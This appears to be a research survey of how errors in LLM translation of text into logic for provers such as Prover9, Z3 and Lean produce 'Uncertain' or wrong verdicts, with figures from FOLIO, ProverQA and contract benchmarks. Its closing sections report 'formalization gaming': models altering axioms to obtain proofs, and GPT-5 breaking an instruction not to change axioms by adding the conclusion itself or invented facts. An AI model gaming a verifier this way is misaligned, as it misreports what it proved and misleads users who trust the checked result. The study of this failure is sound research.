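*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming, where the formula describes what a program should do and the goal is to show that the program does it. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. A model translated this task 30 times, and only 5 of the translations were correct. The most common formula, which came up 8 times, permits the answer −1 even when such a position exists. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is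 1, counting positions from 0, because only the number in position 1 is smaller than the one before it. A faulty program that returns −1 still satisfies the most common formula.

A pipeline with three verdicts also runs the prover on the negation of the goal, and there the roles swap. If the model's goal g′ is stronger than the faithful goal g, then every structure that makes g′ true makes g true. It follows that every structure that makes g false makes g′ false, so ¬g′ is weaker than ¬g. A goal that is too strong therefore makes True harder to reach and False easier. (Prover9 also negates the goal internally during each run, but this is only its method of proving the goal and swaps nothing.)

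Clark and Katz's ambiguous sentence shows how this can produce a wrong answer. The two students are again Ann, who read only *Walden*, and Ben, who read only *Emma*. If the conclusion "Every student read a book" means only that each read some book or other, the correct verdict is True. But if the model writes the stronger formula, the prover fails to prove it and then proves its negation, so the pipeline returns False.

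Errors in the axioms don't swap direction between the two runs, because both runs use the same axioms. Axioms that are too weak can prevent a proof of the goal or of its negation, and axioms that are too strong can make either one wrongly provable. The table gives the possible verdicts for each direction of error, assuming that the text is consistent, the rest of the translation is faithful and the prover finds every proof that exists.

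| Error | Correct verdict is True | Correct verdict is Uncertain | Correct verdict is False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms too weak | True or Uncertain | Uncertain | False or Uncertain |
| Axioms too strong but consistent | True | Any of the three | False |
| Axioms contradictory | Goal and negation both provable | Goal and negation both provable | Goal and negation both provable |
| Goal too strong | Any of the three | Uncertain or False | False |
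| Goal too weak | True | Uncertain or True | Any of the three |

Weakening an axiom is the only error here that can never produce a wrong definite verdict. We therefore can't conclude from logic alone that translation errors usually make the goal unprovable, because that also depends on how often models weaken axioms rather than make the other errors.

### Why a split vocabulary usually blocks a proof

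When a model gives one concept two names, information cannot pass from the formulas that use one name to the formulas that use the other. William Craig's interpolation theorem, published in 1957, makes this precise. As ten Cate and Comer state it, if a formula φ entails a formula ψ, then there is a formula, called an interpolant, that follows from φ, entails ψ and contains only predicates and names that occur in both φ and ψ.

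In one example, φ means that there is a cat and that every cat is big and green. φ entails ψ, where ψ means that something big is a cat or a dog. One interpolant is "something is big and a cat". "Green" occurs only in φ and "dog" only in ψ, so neither can appear in the interpolant.

GPT-3.5's translation about squares fails this test. Let φ be its first axiom, `all x (Square(x) -> FourSides(x))`, and let ψ be the rest of the problem, which is that if everything `FourSided` is a shape, then all squares are shapes. The only predicate in both is `Square`, so an interpolant would have to follow from φ and use no other predicate. But φ puts no limit on which things are squares, because `FourSides` could be true of everything. The only formulas that qualify are therefore true in every structure, and those don't entail ψ. No interpolant exists, so there is no proof. If both axioms used `FourSides`,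 φ could itself be the interpolant.

A split does no harm when the proof doesn't depend on the divided concept, or when another axiom connects the two names, as `all x all y (Father(x,y) -> Parent(x,y))` would. It also cannot create a false proof. ten Cate and Comer note that a valid formula stays valid if one predicate replaces another throughout, so merging the split names turns any proof that uses them into a proof from the faithful axioms. The same reasoning covers a hidden negation such as `NotLike` and a compound such as `NaziGermanPolitician`, which one can replace throughout with the three separate predicates.

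Giving two concepts the same name keeps every existing proof but can add false ones, as when flying to LGA and flying from LGA both became `Flies(Susan, LGA)`. To keep the vocabulary consistent, *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* generates one set of predicates for the premises and conclusion together before translating any of them.

### Why contradictory axioms prove everything

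If the axioms contradict each other, no structure makes all of them true, so no structure makes them all true and the goal false. The axioms therefore entail every goal.

If the axioms include both `Left(Jane)` and `-Left(Jane)`, the goal `Dragon(Max)` follows in two steps. First, `Left(Jane)` implies `Left(Jane) | Dragon(Max)`, since an "or" is true whenever one side is. Then `-Left(Jane)` rules out `Left(Jane)`, which leaves `Dragon(Max)`. Prover9 doesn't need these steps, because it adds `-Dragon(Max)` to the axioms and searches for a contradiction, which the axioms already contain.

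A translation can introduce a contradiction that is not in the text. If a text states that Susan flies to LGA and does not fly from LGA, a model that uses `Flies` for both relations will write `Flies(Susan, LGA)` and its negation. Giunchiglia and Walsh (1990) named this danger for simplified axioms in *Abstracting into Inconsistent Spaces (or, the "False Proof" Problem)*. Their later paper adds that some very common and useful kinds of simplification each make at least one consistent set of axioms inconsistent.

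A translation that uses different symbols for the same concept can hide a real contradiction as well as block a proof. By Abraham Robinson's joint consistency theorem, which ten Cate and Comer derive from Craig's interpolation theorem, two consistent sets of axioms conflict only if one entails some sentence in their shared vocabulary and the other entails its negation.

When a translation error makes the premises contradictory, the verdict depends on the pipeline. Putra and colleagues' pipeline returns Uncertain if both the goal and its negation are provable, whereas Canoğlu and Qara's algorithm would stop after proving the goal and return True. Trying to prove both exposes the contradiction. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to reason with a solver, includes a transcript in which a model found that both the hypothesis and its negation conflicted with the premises, then tested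 the premises alone and confirmed that they were contradictory. Testing for contradictions cannot detect axioms that are too strong but consistent.

### How many proofs survive

The case for expecting mostly lost proofs rests on the number of premises that a proof needs. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of translating each needed premise fully, and that errors in different premises are independent. The chance that all n premises come through is then 0.95ⁿ:

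- A proof from five premises survives 77% of the time.
- A proof from eight premises survives 66% of the time.

At 99% per premise, the figures rise to 95% and 92%.

Errors are probably not independent, because one poor choice of predicate can damage several premises at once. If errors always affected all the needed premises of a text together, 95% of proofs would survive, whatever their length. If no text had more than one error, 75% of proofs with five needed premises would survive, and 60% of those with eight. Long proofs are therefore fragile unless errors cluster heavily.

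When the text leaves a question open, a translation error produces a false proof only if it supplies the missing link or creates a contradiction, and most errors do neither. GPT-3.5's rule about Istanbul number plates, for example, was far too strong but didn't affect the answer. With eight premises and the same 5% error rate, about 34% of texts would contain at least one error. If one error in twenty completed a proof, about 2% of open questions would receive a wrong definite verdict. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and the result is roughly proportional to it.

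The calculation also leaves out errors in the goal. A single mistake that makes the goal too weak is enough to produce a wrong verdict, however long the chain of premises. These errors matter most in mathematics, where the model translates only the statement to prove.

### The extreme value theorem, mistranslated twice

In Lean, the conditions of a theorem are part of the statement to prove. Dropping a condition therefore makes the goal stronger, because the conclusion now has to hold in more cases. The extreme value theorem is the earlier example about a continuous function attaining its maximum. In simplified notation, with K for the set and f for the function, the three versions in *The Faithfulness Gap* are:

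```
(A) K compact and nonempty, f continuous on K:
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

(B) K compact, f continuous on K:
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

(C) K compact and nonempty, f continuous on K:
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Version A is faithful. Version B omits "nonempty", which makes it too strong. It is false for the empty set, which is compact but contains no x, so every attempt to prove it will fail. A user who suspects an error could prove its negation.

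Version C swaps the quantifiers, which makes it too weak. Taking x = y proves it without using compactness or continuity. Its conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where f has no maximum. Lean would accept the proof, and a user who looked only at the result would believe the model had proved the extreme value theorem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* describes failures like C as the most likely in practice because they remain provable. Provability explains why they would survive a filter that discards statements the prover cannot prove, but not why a model would write them more often.

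Another of the paper's examples is a goal that is too strong, although the paper treats it as a difference of convention that doesn't affect what can be proved. The theorem is about groups, which are collections with an operation, such as addition, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. It states that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity element to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which don't require elements to have inverses, and this makes the statement false. For example, the map from pairs of natural numbers to their sums sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

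Adding a condition weakens a theorem because the theorem then covers fewer cases. If the conditions contradict each other, nothing can meet them and any conclusion follows, as in the CombiBench problem that requires sequences to have a period no sequence could have.

This reasoning doesn't show how often each direction of error occurs. If models mostly lose facts and split names, their errors will mostly lead to a verdict of Uncertain. If they often drop the conditions of rules or write weak goals, wrong definite verdicts will be more common. *The Faithfulness Gap* tested deliberately altered statements and found that failure to find a proof exposed 62% of dropped conditions and 46% of quantifier errors. Fixed rules generated those errors, so the test doesn't show how often a model would make them.

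## How often errors end in "Uncertain" and how often in a wrong answer

Several experiments report their results separately for each verdict, so readers can count how often a pipeline wrongly answers Uncertain and how often it gives a wrong definite verdict. In these counts, an error is any disagreement with the benchmark's official answer, whether or not a mistranslation caused it.

### GPT-4 with Prover9 in 2023

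Olausson and colleagues removed 22 problems that contained mistakes from a set of 204 FOLIO problems and tested GPT-4 on the remaining 182. With eight worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 translated each problem ten times. Prover9 gave a verdict on every translation it could parse, and the most common verdict became the answer. For comparison, GPT-4 also answered the problems by reasoning step by step in English, again with a vote over ten attempts.

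GPT-4 was about equally accurate with Prover9 (72.5%) and when reasoning in English (75.3%), and the difference could easily be chance. But its errors differed. With Prover9, it answered Uncertain more often, 57% of the time compared with 41% in English. Its definite answers had higher precision with Prover9 (93% compared with 81%) but lower recall (60% compared with 75%).

These percentages imply that GPT-4 made about 50 errors with Prover9 and about 45 when reasoning in English. With Prover9, about 42 errors were wrong Uncertains, about 5 were wrong definite verdicts, and the rest produced no verdict. In English, about 25 were wrong Uncertains and about 20 were wrong definite verdicts.

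Olausson and colleagues explain the pattern by calling translation "a lossy process". The formulas often omit information from the premises, as when a compound name hides a fact, but they "rarely contain false information", so they are more likely to lose a proof than to create a false one. The vote probably also helped, because ten translations that each omit a different needed fact all lead to Uncertain, whereas a wrong answer based on an invented link wins only if the link recurs in several translations.

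Some of the 50 errors may come from flaws in the problems rather than from GPT-4. Of the 21 problems that both methods failed on, Olausson and colleagues found 16 to be ambiguous or wrongly specified.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* repeated the experiment with five smaller open models. Its breakdown by verdict for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern. The model answered Uncertain too rarely without Prover9. It gave that answer more often with the prover, and some of those answers were wrong because it had used overlapping predicates such as `Dog` and `CuteDog`.

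### Five newer models on four benchmarks

The study by Canoğlu and Qara allows a more detailed count. It mainly examines a method that checks a model's reasoning one step at a time, but it also tests translating whole problems as a baseline. The five models are DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

In the baseline, a model receives all the premises and the conclusion at once, together with one worked example. It declares its predicates and constants, describes each in words, and writes one formula per sentence. If the output is unusable, the model gets one more try. Prover9 then attempts the goal and its negation separately, each with a time limit, and the pipeline returns a definite verdict only if exactly one of them is proved. Under this rule, contradictory axioms that let Prover9 prove both should lead to Uncertain. (The study's step-by-step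 method uses a different rule and stops at the first proof.)

The benchmarks differ in how hard they are to translate:

- FOLIO contributes the same 182 problems that Olausson and colleagues used, with about five premises each.
- ProofWriter contributes 225 problems that a program generated, with about 15 short premises and proofs of one to five steps.
- ProverQA contributes 210 problems in which a language model wrote the text and a prover confirmed the labels. They have about 18 premises and need six to nine steps.
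- PrOntoQA contributes 200 problems whose answer is always True or False. All five models got every one right, so it has no errors to count.

For the other three benchmarks, Canoğlu and Qara report these figures for whole-problem translation, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | True: precision / recall | False: precision / recall | Uncertain: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 90.7% / 71.4% | 98.8% / 61.9% | 66.6% / 96.3% |
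| ProofWriter | 100% / 95.7% | 100% / 95.7% | 92.1% / 100% |
| ProverQA | 82.0% / 66.6% | 98.5% / 55.4% | 59.8% / 92.6% |

The counts below for each kind of error are calculated from these percentages and the number of problems with each label. FOLIO has 63 problems labeled True, 54 labeled False and 65 labeled Uncertain. Five models attempted each problem, which makes 315, 270 and 325 runs, or 910 in all.

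- **True:** 71.4% of 315 is 225 correct verdicts. They make up 90.7% of all True verdicts, so there were 225 / 0.907 = 248, of which 23 were wrong.
- **False:** 61.9% of 270 is 167 correct verdicts, and 167 / 0.988 = 169, so 2 were wrong.
- **Uncertain:** 96.3% of 325 is 313 correct verdicts, and 313 / 0.666 = 470, so 157 were wrong.

That accounts for 887 verdicts, and the other 23 runs gave no usable result. The 705 correct verdicts match the average accuracy of 77.5% that Canoğlu and Qara report. The same calculation for the other benchmarks, which have equal numbers of problems for each label, completes the table:

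| Benchmark | Runs | Errors | Wrong Uncertain | Wrong definite verdict | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 910 | 205 | 157 | 25 | 23 |
| ProverQA | 1,050 | 299 | 218 | 54 | 27 |
| ProofWriter | 1,125 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,085 | 536 | 407 | 79 | 50 |

About three quarters of the errors were wrong "Uncertain" verdicts and 15% were wrong definite verdicts, which supports the claim that errors usually end in an unprovable goal. Whether 15% counts as "seldom" depends on the use, but wrong definite verdicts occurred in about 3% of runs on FOLIO and 5% on ProverQA, the two harder benchmarks.

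### True where the answer was False

The wrong definite verdicts were very uneven. On FOLIO 23 of the 25 were Trues, and on ProverQA 51 of the 54 were.

Many of the wrong definite verdicts were also the opposite of the official answer. On FOLIO, the models failed to answer Uncertain in only 12 of the 325 runs on open questions (those the text does not settle). At most 12 of the 25 wrong definite verdicts can have come from those runs, so at least 13 were True where the answer was False, or the reverse. On ProverQA, at least 28 of the 54 wrong definite verdicts were reversed in this way. Few of the wrong verdicts were False, so most of these reversals must have been True where the answer was False.

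Axioms that are too strong but consistent cannot cause such a reversal if the goal is faithful. The cause must be something else, such as a goal that was too weak, a reversed rule (which is neither stronger nor weaker than the original), contradictory axioms or a mistaken official answer. Contradictory axioms should have produced Uncertain under the baseline's rule, but they would produce True if Prover9 proved the goal and then ran out of time on the negation. It is not possible to tell from the counts which of these causes was responsible.

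### Is translation still the more cautious method?

Canoğlu and Qara also recorded the verdicts that the same five models gave after writing out a proof in English, before any prover checked it. These can be compared with GPT-4's results on the same 182 problems, 36% of which have Uncertain as the official answer. The figures for the newer models are again derived from the reported precision and recall.

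| Models and method, on FOLIO | Share of Uncertain verdicts | Precision of definite verdicts | Recall of definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning in English | 41% | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-4, translation and Prover9 | 57% | 93% | 60% |
| Five newer models, reasoning in English | 45% | 91% | 77% |
| Five newer models, translation and Prover9 | 52% | 94% | 67% |

The two studies used different prompts and voting, so small differences between their results mean little. But translation remained highly precise while reasoning in English became almost as precise. The prover's advantage in avoiding wrong definite verdicts on FOLIO shrank from 12 percentage points to about 3.

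On ProverQA the pattern reversed. The newer models answered Uncertain 63% of the time when reasoning in English and 52% of the time with translation. Their definite verdicts had 91% precision and 51% recall in English, compared with 89% and 61% with translation. Canoğlu and Qara found that the models tended to write correct steps but stop too early, which matters more when a proof needs six to nine steps. A prover keeps searching, so it recovers more of the definite answers, including some that follow only from a faulty translation.

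### Errors that may not be translation errors

Nobody traced each of the 536 errors to a formula, and some of the wrong Uncertains probably have other causes.

A time limit could produce a wrong Uncertain answer on a hard problem even when the translation is faithful. When Prover9 could read a translation but found no proof in time, Canoğlu and Qara treated the attempt as unproved, and two unproved attempts counted as Uncertain. Models that write their own proofs can also give up. Kim and colleagues let their models report Uncertain as "an honest exit when proofs fail", even on a benchmark where Uncertain is never the correct answer.

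Wrong labels in the benchmark are another cause. Canoğlu and Qara give the example of a FOLIO problem about the restaurant chain Subway. The premises imply that Subway does not receive many negative reviews. Another premise is that some restaurants without take-out service do. The conclusion to be tested is that Subway has no take-out service, and the official answer is False. That answer would require all restaurants without take-out service to receive many negative reviews. A faithful translation therefore gives Uncertain, which counts as an error. Because five models attempted each problem, a single wrong label can add five errors.

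Other researchers have found similar faults. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists seven FOLIO training problems with annotation errors, including one where a wrong official formula may have led to a wrong label. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, ran a theorem prover on FOLIO's official formulas to see whether they produce the official answers. Of 203 validation problems, 154 passed and 10 more passed after automatic repairs, which left 39 for people to review. Most of those 39 may still have correct labels, since the fault may lie in the official formulas, which the pipelines in this section never use. Ni and colleagues report potential label errors in 1.5% of the validation set.

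The next test, on the cleaned version, used Gemini 2.5 Flash with Z3 as the solver. Z3 checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, so it can prove a goal by refutation, as Prover9 does. The pipeline answered 66 of 73 True questions correctly, 47 of 61 False ones and 63 of 69 Uncertain ones. So at most 6 of the 69 Uncertain questions received a definite verdict, while 21 of the 27 errors were on questions with a definite answer. These figures don't show how many of those 21 were answered "Uncertain" and how many received the opposite verdict. As with the newer models, False was harder to reach than True.

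The benchmarks are also easier to translate than most real text. FOLIO's premises are short, separate sentences that contain nearly everything the proof needs. Olausson and colleagues expect translation to be harder in longer paragraphs, where the same information can be formalized in many ways and more of it has to be inferred. Most of the five newer models are small, fast versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may make fewer or different errors.

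### How far to trust each verdict

On FOLIO, the newer models' definite verdicts were right 392 times out of 417 (94%), and their Uncertain verdicts were right 313 times out of 470 (67%). The corresponding figures were 89% and 60% on ProverQA, and 100% and 92% on ProofWriter. An Uncertain verdict means only that no proof was found, so a user who takes it to mean that the text leaves the question open will often be mistaken.

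These rates depend on how many of the questions are open, meaning that they have no definite answer. On FOLIO, the pipeline returned Uncertain for 27% of the questions that had a definite answer and for 96% of the open ones. If a user asked 1,000 questions of similar difficulty and only 100 were open, the pipeline would return about 96 correct Uncertains and 242 wrong ones, so fewer than three in ten Uncertains would be correct.

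Definite verdicts are less reliable when most questions are open, as when a user tests many speculative conclusions against a text and most neither follow from it nor conflict with it. If 900 of the 1,000 questions are open, the pipeline would give about 67 correct definite verdicts and, in the worst case that FOLIO's figures allow, about 35 wrong ones. In that case, a definite verdict would be right only about two times in three.

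### Real contracts

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test based on legal text, ContractNLI, a benchmark built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a contract passage with a hypothesis, and the labels Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral correspond to True, False and Uncertain.

The original labels reflect how a person would interpret a contract, so Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 items by strict logic. For example, one passage restricts the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. They relabelled this item Neutral because nothing in the passage establishes that the agreement states the purpose. In total, 71 items moved from Entailment to Neutral. Additional variants brought the test set to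 610 items.

Five models translated the items into logic for Z3, and also answered them directly. Adding up the error rates that Wang and colleagues report for each pair of labels gives the following shares of all items:

| Model | Wrong Uncertain, with Z3 | Wrong definite verdict, with Z3 | Wrong definite verdict, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 4.8% | 33.6% |
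| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.9% | 2.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 8.9% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0% | 16.0% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 18.3% | 35.9% |

Every model answered "Uncertain" wrongly more often than it gave a wrong definite verdict, and every model gave fewer wrong definite verdicts with Z3 than without it. The ratio of wrong "Uncertain" answers to wrong definite verdicts was twelve to one for DeepSeek but only slightly above one to one for Qwen. Overall accuracy was lower than these error rates imply (74.5% for Claude, for example), presumably because some runs produced no usable verdict, since Wang and colleagues found that faulty solver code was one of the main failures.

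The instructions may explain why wrong definite verdicts were so common. Wang and colleagues told the models to write the assumptions of the legal context as explicit formulas, because a proof can use only what is written down. This helps recover facts that a lawyer would take for granted, but every added assumption makes the axioms stronger. For four of the five models, most of the wrong definite verdicts were Entailments on items labelled Neutral. Two human annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and their disagreements were also mostly between Entailment and Neutral. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may therefore rest on assumptions that a reasonable reader would grant.

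### Results that point the other way

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, describe a system in which a model extracts facts from a text twice and a program derives the answer. If the two attempts disagree, the system withholds its answer. Subtracting the share of correct answers from the share of questions answered gives the rate of wrong ones:

| Task and model | Wrong answers | Withheld answers |
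|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 9.0% | 20.1% |
| Medical calculations, Seed | 5.5% | 22.0% |
| Medical calculations, DeepSeek | 3.1% | 33.4% |

With the model Seed, wrong answers on contracts outnumbered withheld ones, so errors cannot be relied on to result in no answer. A withheld answer differs slightly from an "Uncertain" because it results from a disagreement between two attempts, not a missing proof. A model that misreads a clause the same way twice will pass the agreement test. Li and colleagues counted 252 wrong answers by DeepSeek on which both attempts agreed. A further check against the source text withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers.

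Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) contradict the claim most strongly in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*. They had five models translate problems from four benchmarks into input for Z3 and compared the results with the models' direct answers. For models that struggled to reason on their own, translation often raised recall sharply and lowered precision, because the models gave formal answers more often and added false positives. Olausson and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, but the newer models' results on ProverQA are similar.

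Ganguly and colleagues also found evidence for the claim. On benchmarks where models did better by answering directly, translation usually did worse because it missed correct answers, which they attribute to failed formalizations. On FOLIO, one of these benchmarks, translation lowered accuracy by 17 to 45 percentage points, far more than in Canoğlu and Qara's tests. The gap between the two studies suggests that results depend heavily on the models' instructions and the target language, and that no single error rate applies to all translation.

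Part of the disagreement may come from the question format. Two of the four benchmarks, StrategyQA and PrOntoQA, allow only two answers, so a pipeline that loses a needed fact cannot answer "Uncertain" on them. If it treats every failed proof as "no", losing the fact produces a wrong answer whenever the correct answer is "yes".

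## When a mistranslation produces a false proof

When a pipeline gives a wrong definite verdict, the prover has usually found a real proof from formulas that don't match the text. The counts for whole-problem translation show that this happens but don't identify the mistranslated formulas. Canoğlu and Qara traced another set of such proofs mostly to contradictory axioms. Kim and colleagues found models assuming the conclusion or choosing a reading that made it easy to prove. In mathematics, where the model normally adds no axioms, the main danger is a goal that is too weak.

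### Contradictory axioms in practice

In the main method of Canoğlu and Qara's study, a model lists intermediate reasoning steps in English, notes which premises or earlier steps support each one, and gives a verdict. The pipeline translates each step separately and keeps those that Prover9 can prove from their supports. The model's verdict can change only if it is Uncertain. In that case, Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion from the premises and the retained steps, and then tries to prove the negation. The first proof it finds replaces the Uncertain verdict with True or False.

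The pipeline replaced 378 verdicts in this way, and 52 of the new ones were wrong. Canoğlu and Qara checked the formulas with Z3 and found that the axioms contradicted each other in 41 of the 52 cases, so Prover9 could have proved any goal. The pipeline tries to prove the conclusion before its negation, so it labeled all 41 True. The official answer was False for 28 of them and Uncertain for 13.

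One case concerns a woman named Michelle. The premises imply that she thinks outside the box, and one of them states that she cannot express herself. Another premise is that everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. In Prover9's notation, GPT-5 Nano's translation of that rule is:

```
all x (ThinksOutsideBox(x) | BringsJoyToAdults(x) -> ExpressSelf(x)).
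```

Since Michelle thinks outside the box, this rule implies that she can express herself, which contradicts the other premise. The pipeline tested the conclusion that Michelle is creative and returned True.

ProverQA, the benchmark that contains this puzzle, treats "either … or" as exclusive, so the rule should cover only people who do exactly one of the two things. Michelle thinks outside the box but cannot express herself, so she must bring joy to adults. Other premises imply that she also inspires children, and that if she were creative, she would do only one of these two things. So she is not creative, and the official answer is False.

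Many people would naturally read the rule as GPT-5 Nano did. But a person who noticed that this reading made the story contradictory would probably try the other one, which this pipeline never does. The inclusive "or" is in the rule's condition, so it makes the rule apply to more people and strengthens the axioms.

Contradictory axioms also produced 28 verdicts that were correct only because the official answer was True. Counting both correct and incorrect verdicts, the translated premises were already contradictory in 56 of the 69 cases, and in 17 of those 56 the model had translated an exclusive "either … or" as inclusive. In the remaining 13 cases, an intermediate step introduced the contradiction. Some of those steps were comments on the reasoning rather than facts about the story. For instance, the pipeline translated "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice" as a formula that is false in every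 structure.

Nearly all of these cases came from ProverQA, where they account for about a third of the replaced verdicts. Its problems are long; Michelle's, for example, has 35 premises. A proof is lost only when there is an error in a premise it needs, but a contradiction can arise among premises unrelated to the question. On FOLIO, where problems are much shorter, all six wrong replacements came from consistent axioms.

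### How the verdict rule hides or exposes a contradiction

The same contradictory axioms can lead to any verdict, depending on how the pipeline uses the prover. The table applies when the prover has enough time to find every proof.

| Rule | Result with contradictory axioms |
|---|---|
| Try the goal, then its negation, and stop at the first proof | True |
| Try the negation, then the goal, and stop at the first proof | False |
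| Try both, and give a definite verdict only if exactly one succeeds | Uncertain |
| Test the axioms for a contradiction before trying either | A warning |

Canoğlu and Qara's whole-problem baseline requires exactly one success, so it should return Uncertain for axioms like Michelle's, where their method of replacing verdicts returned True. Errors therefore tend to end in Uncertain partly because of the baseline's rule. A pipeline that stopped at the first proof would return more wrong Trues from the same translations.

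If a pipeline requires exactly one proof to succeed and does not record when both do, the resulting Uncertain looks like one caused by a missing fact. The rule also does not prevent every wrong True, since the baseline still gave 51 on ProverQA.

Testing the axioms first is more informative, but it can lower a pipeline's score. Canoğlu and Qara calculated what would happen on ProverQA if their method refused to replace a verdict whenever the axioms were contradictory. The share of replacements that were correct would rise from 78.4% to 96.4%, but overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 percentage points. The following breakdown, worked out from their counts, explains the fall:

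- 27 lucky Trues would go back to Uncertain and become errors.
- 11 wrong Trues on open questions would go back to Uncertain and become correct.
- 28 wrong Trues would go back to Uncertain where the answer is False, so they would remain errors.

A wrong answer of Uncertain lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer of True, so the last group doesn't improve the score, even though a user would probably prefer Uncertain. A builder who judged the pipeline by accuracy alone would leave the test out.

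A contradiction can also come from the source text. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems whose English premises already conflict. A warning about such a text is correct, but retranslating it won't remove the conflict.

### Asking two models to prove the wrong answer

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof can obtain a proof by adjusting the axioms. Kim and colleagues tested whether models do this. They call an error "formalization gaming" if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it applies whether or not the model intended to cheat.

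They gave 303 problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of these, 203 came from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a benchmark whose official answers are always yes or no. The Multi-LogiEval problems they chose take three to five steps. Each model attempted every problem three times under each condition and could revise its work when Lean rejected it. In three of the conditions, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass:

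- **Free choice:** The model decided which verdict to prove. Its instructions included an example that ended in Uncertain.
- **Directed:** The model had to prove a specified verdict or report failure. It attempted each problem once for True and once for False.
- **Nudged:** This was the same as the directed condition, but with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and without an example of reporting failure.

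In the fourth condition, the model first translated the problem. It was then given its own translation and told to write the proof without changing the axioms or theorem.

When given a free choice, both models answered Uncertain in about 43% of FOLIO runs and 27% of Multi-LogiEval runs. That rate is only moderately cautious on FOLIO, where the official answer is Uncertain for 34% of problems. On Multi-LogiEval, every Uncertain was a missed answer. The models' definite verdicts were right 94% of the time on FOLIO and 97–98% on Multi-LogiEval.

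The directed and nudged conditions put more pressure on the models. In 2,232 runs of each, the instructions specified a verdict that disagreed with the official answer. The table combines Kim and colleagues' counts of wrong definite verdicts across both models and both benchmarks. For the directed and nudged conditions, it includes only these runs, since only they could end in a wrong definite verdict.

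| Condition | Runs | Wrong definite verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1,818 | 52 | 2.9% |
| Directed | 2,232 | 104 | 4.7% |
| Nudged | 2,232 | 134 | 6.0% |
| Two stages | 1,818 | 238 | 13.1% |

Even when told to prove a wrong answer, the models did so in only about one run in twenty. In the other runs, they reported failure or wrote nothing that Lean accepted.

### Wrong answers from faithful translations

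Many of these wrong answers may not involve a mistranslation at all. Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong one-pass answers, and it classed 95 of them (77%) as faithful. (The one-pass conditions produced 290 wrong definite verdicts over all runs, and the paper doesn't explain how this became 124.)

A valid proof from a faithful and consistent translation cannot give a wrong answer, so something else must have gone wrong in each of the 95 cases. The official answer may be mistaken, the text may contradict itself, the model may have given a verdict it hadn't proved, or the judge may have missed an error.

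Official answers are sometimes debatable. One FOLIO problem has the premise that Beijing is in northern China and the conclusion that it is in southern China. The official answer is Uncertain. Kim and colleagues list this as a labelling error and think the answer should be False. Canoğlu and Qara use the same problem as an example of a model's overconfidence, because no premise rules out a place being in both. Whether False counts as a wrong definite verdict here depends on how much geography the reader may assume.

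The judge also made mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand and found six errors it had missed, such as a substituted predicate, and some correct formulas it had flagged. The true share of faithful translations could therefore differ noticeably from 77%.

Among the 29 translations that the judge classed as unfaithful, the most common fault was an added piece of everyday knowledge (11 cases). Four had wrong quantifiers, and only two used the conclusion as an axiom. Pressure seems to have made unfaithful translations more common. The judge classed 17 of 49 wrong answers (35%) as unfaithful in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 (16%) in the other two one-pass conditions. The numbers are small, but the increase was concentrated in problems whose official answer is Uncertain, where a faithful translation should allow no proof.

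Kim and colleagues ran each problem in both directions, which gave them another check on the translations. A faithful translation of a consistent text can support a proof of True or of False, but not both. After they removed the flawed FOLIO problems, neither model proved both sides of any FOLIO problem in the directed condition. In the nudged condition, GPT-5 proved both sides of four problems, and DeepSeek-R1 never proved both.

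Multi-LogiEval had more such cases, partly because some of its questions are ambiguous. One question is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises imply that the weather was sunny and that Alex was not sunburnt. The goal is provable if it means "if Alex got sunburnt, the weather was sunny", but its negation is provable if it means "Alex got sunburnt and the weather was sunny". The official answer is based on the second meaning.

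### Assumed conclusions and convenient readings

Wrong definite verdicts were far more common when translation and proof were separate stages, even though separating them might seem to make a model less likely to distort the axioms to get a proof. On FOLIO's open questions, the two models gave such verdicts in 145 of 414 runs with two stages, compared with 25 when they worked in one pass with a free choice.

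GPT-5 often broke the instruction to leave the axioms unchanged. It added axioms in 107 of its 909 two-stage runs. After setting aside two cases with flawed problems, Kim and colleagues had the judge classify the rest:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Everyday knowledge absent from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that made the set contradictory | 12 |
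| Another error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

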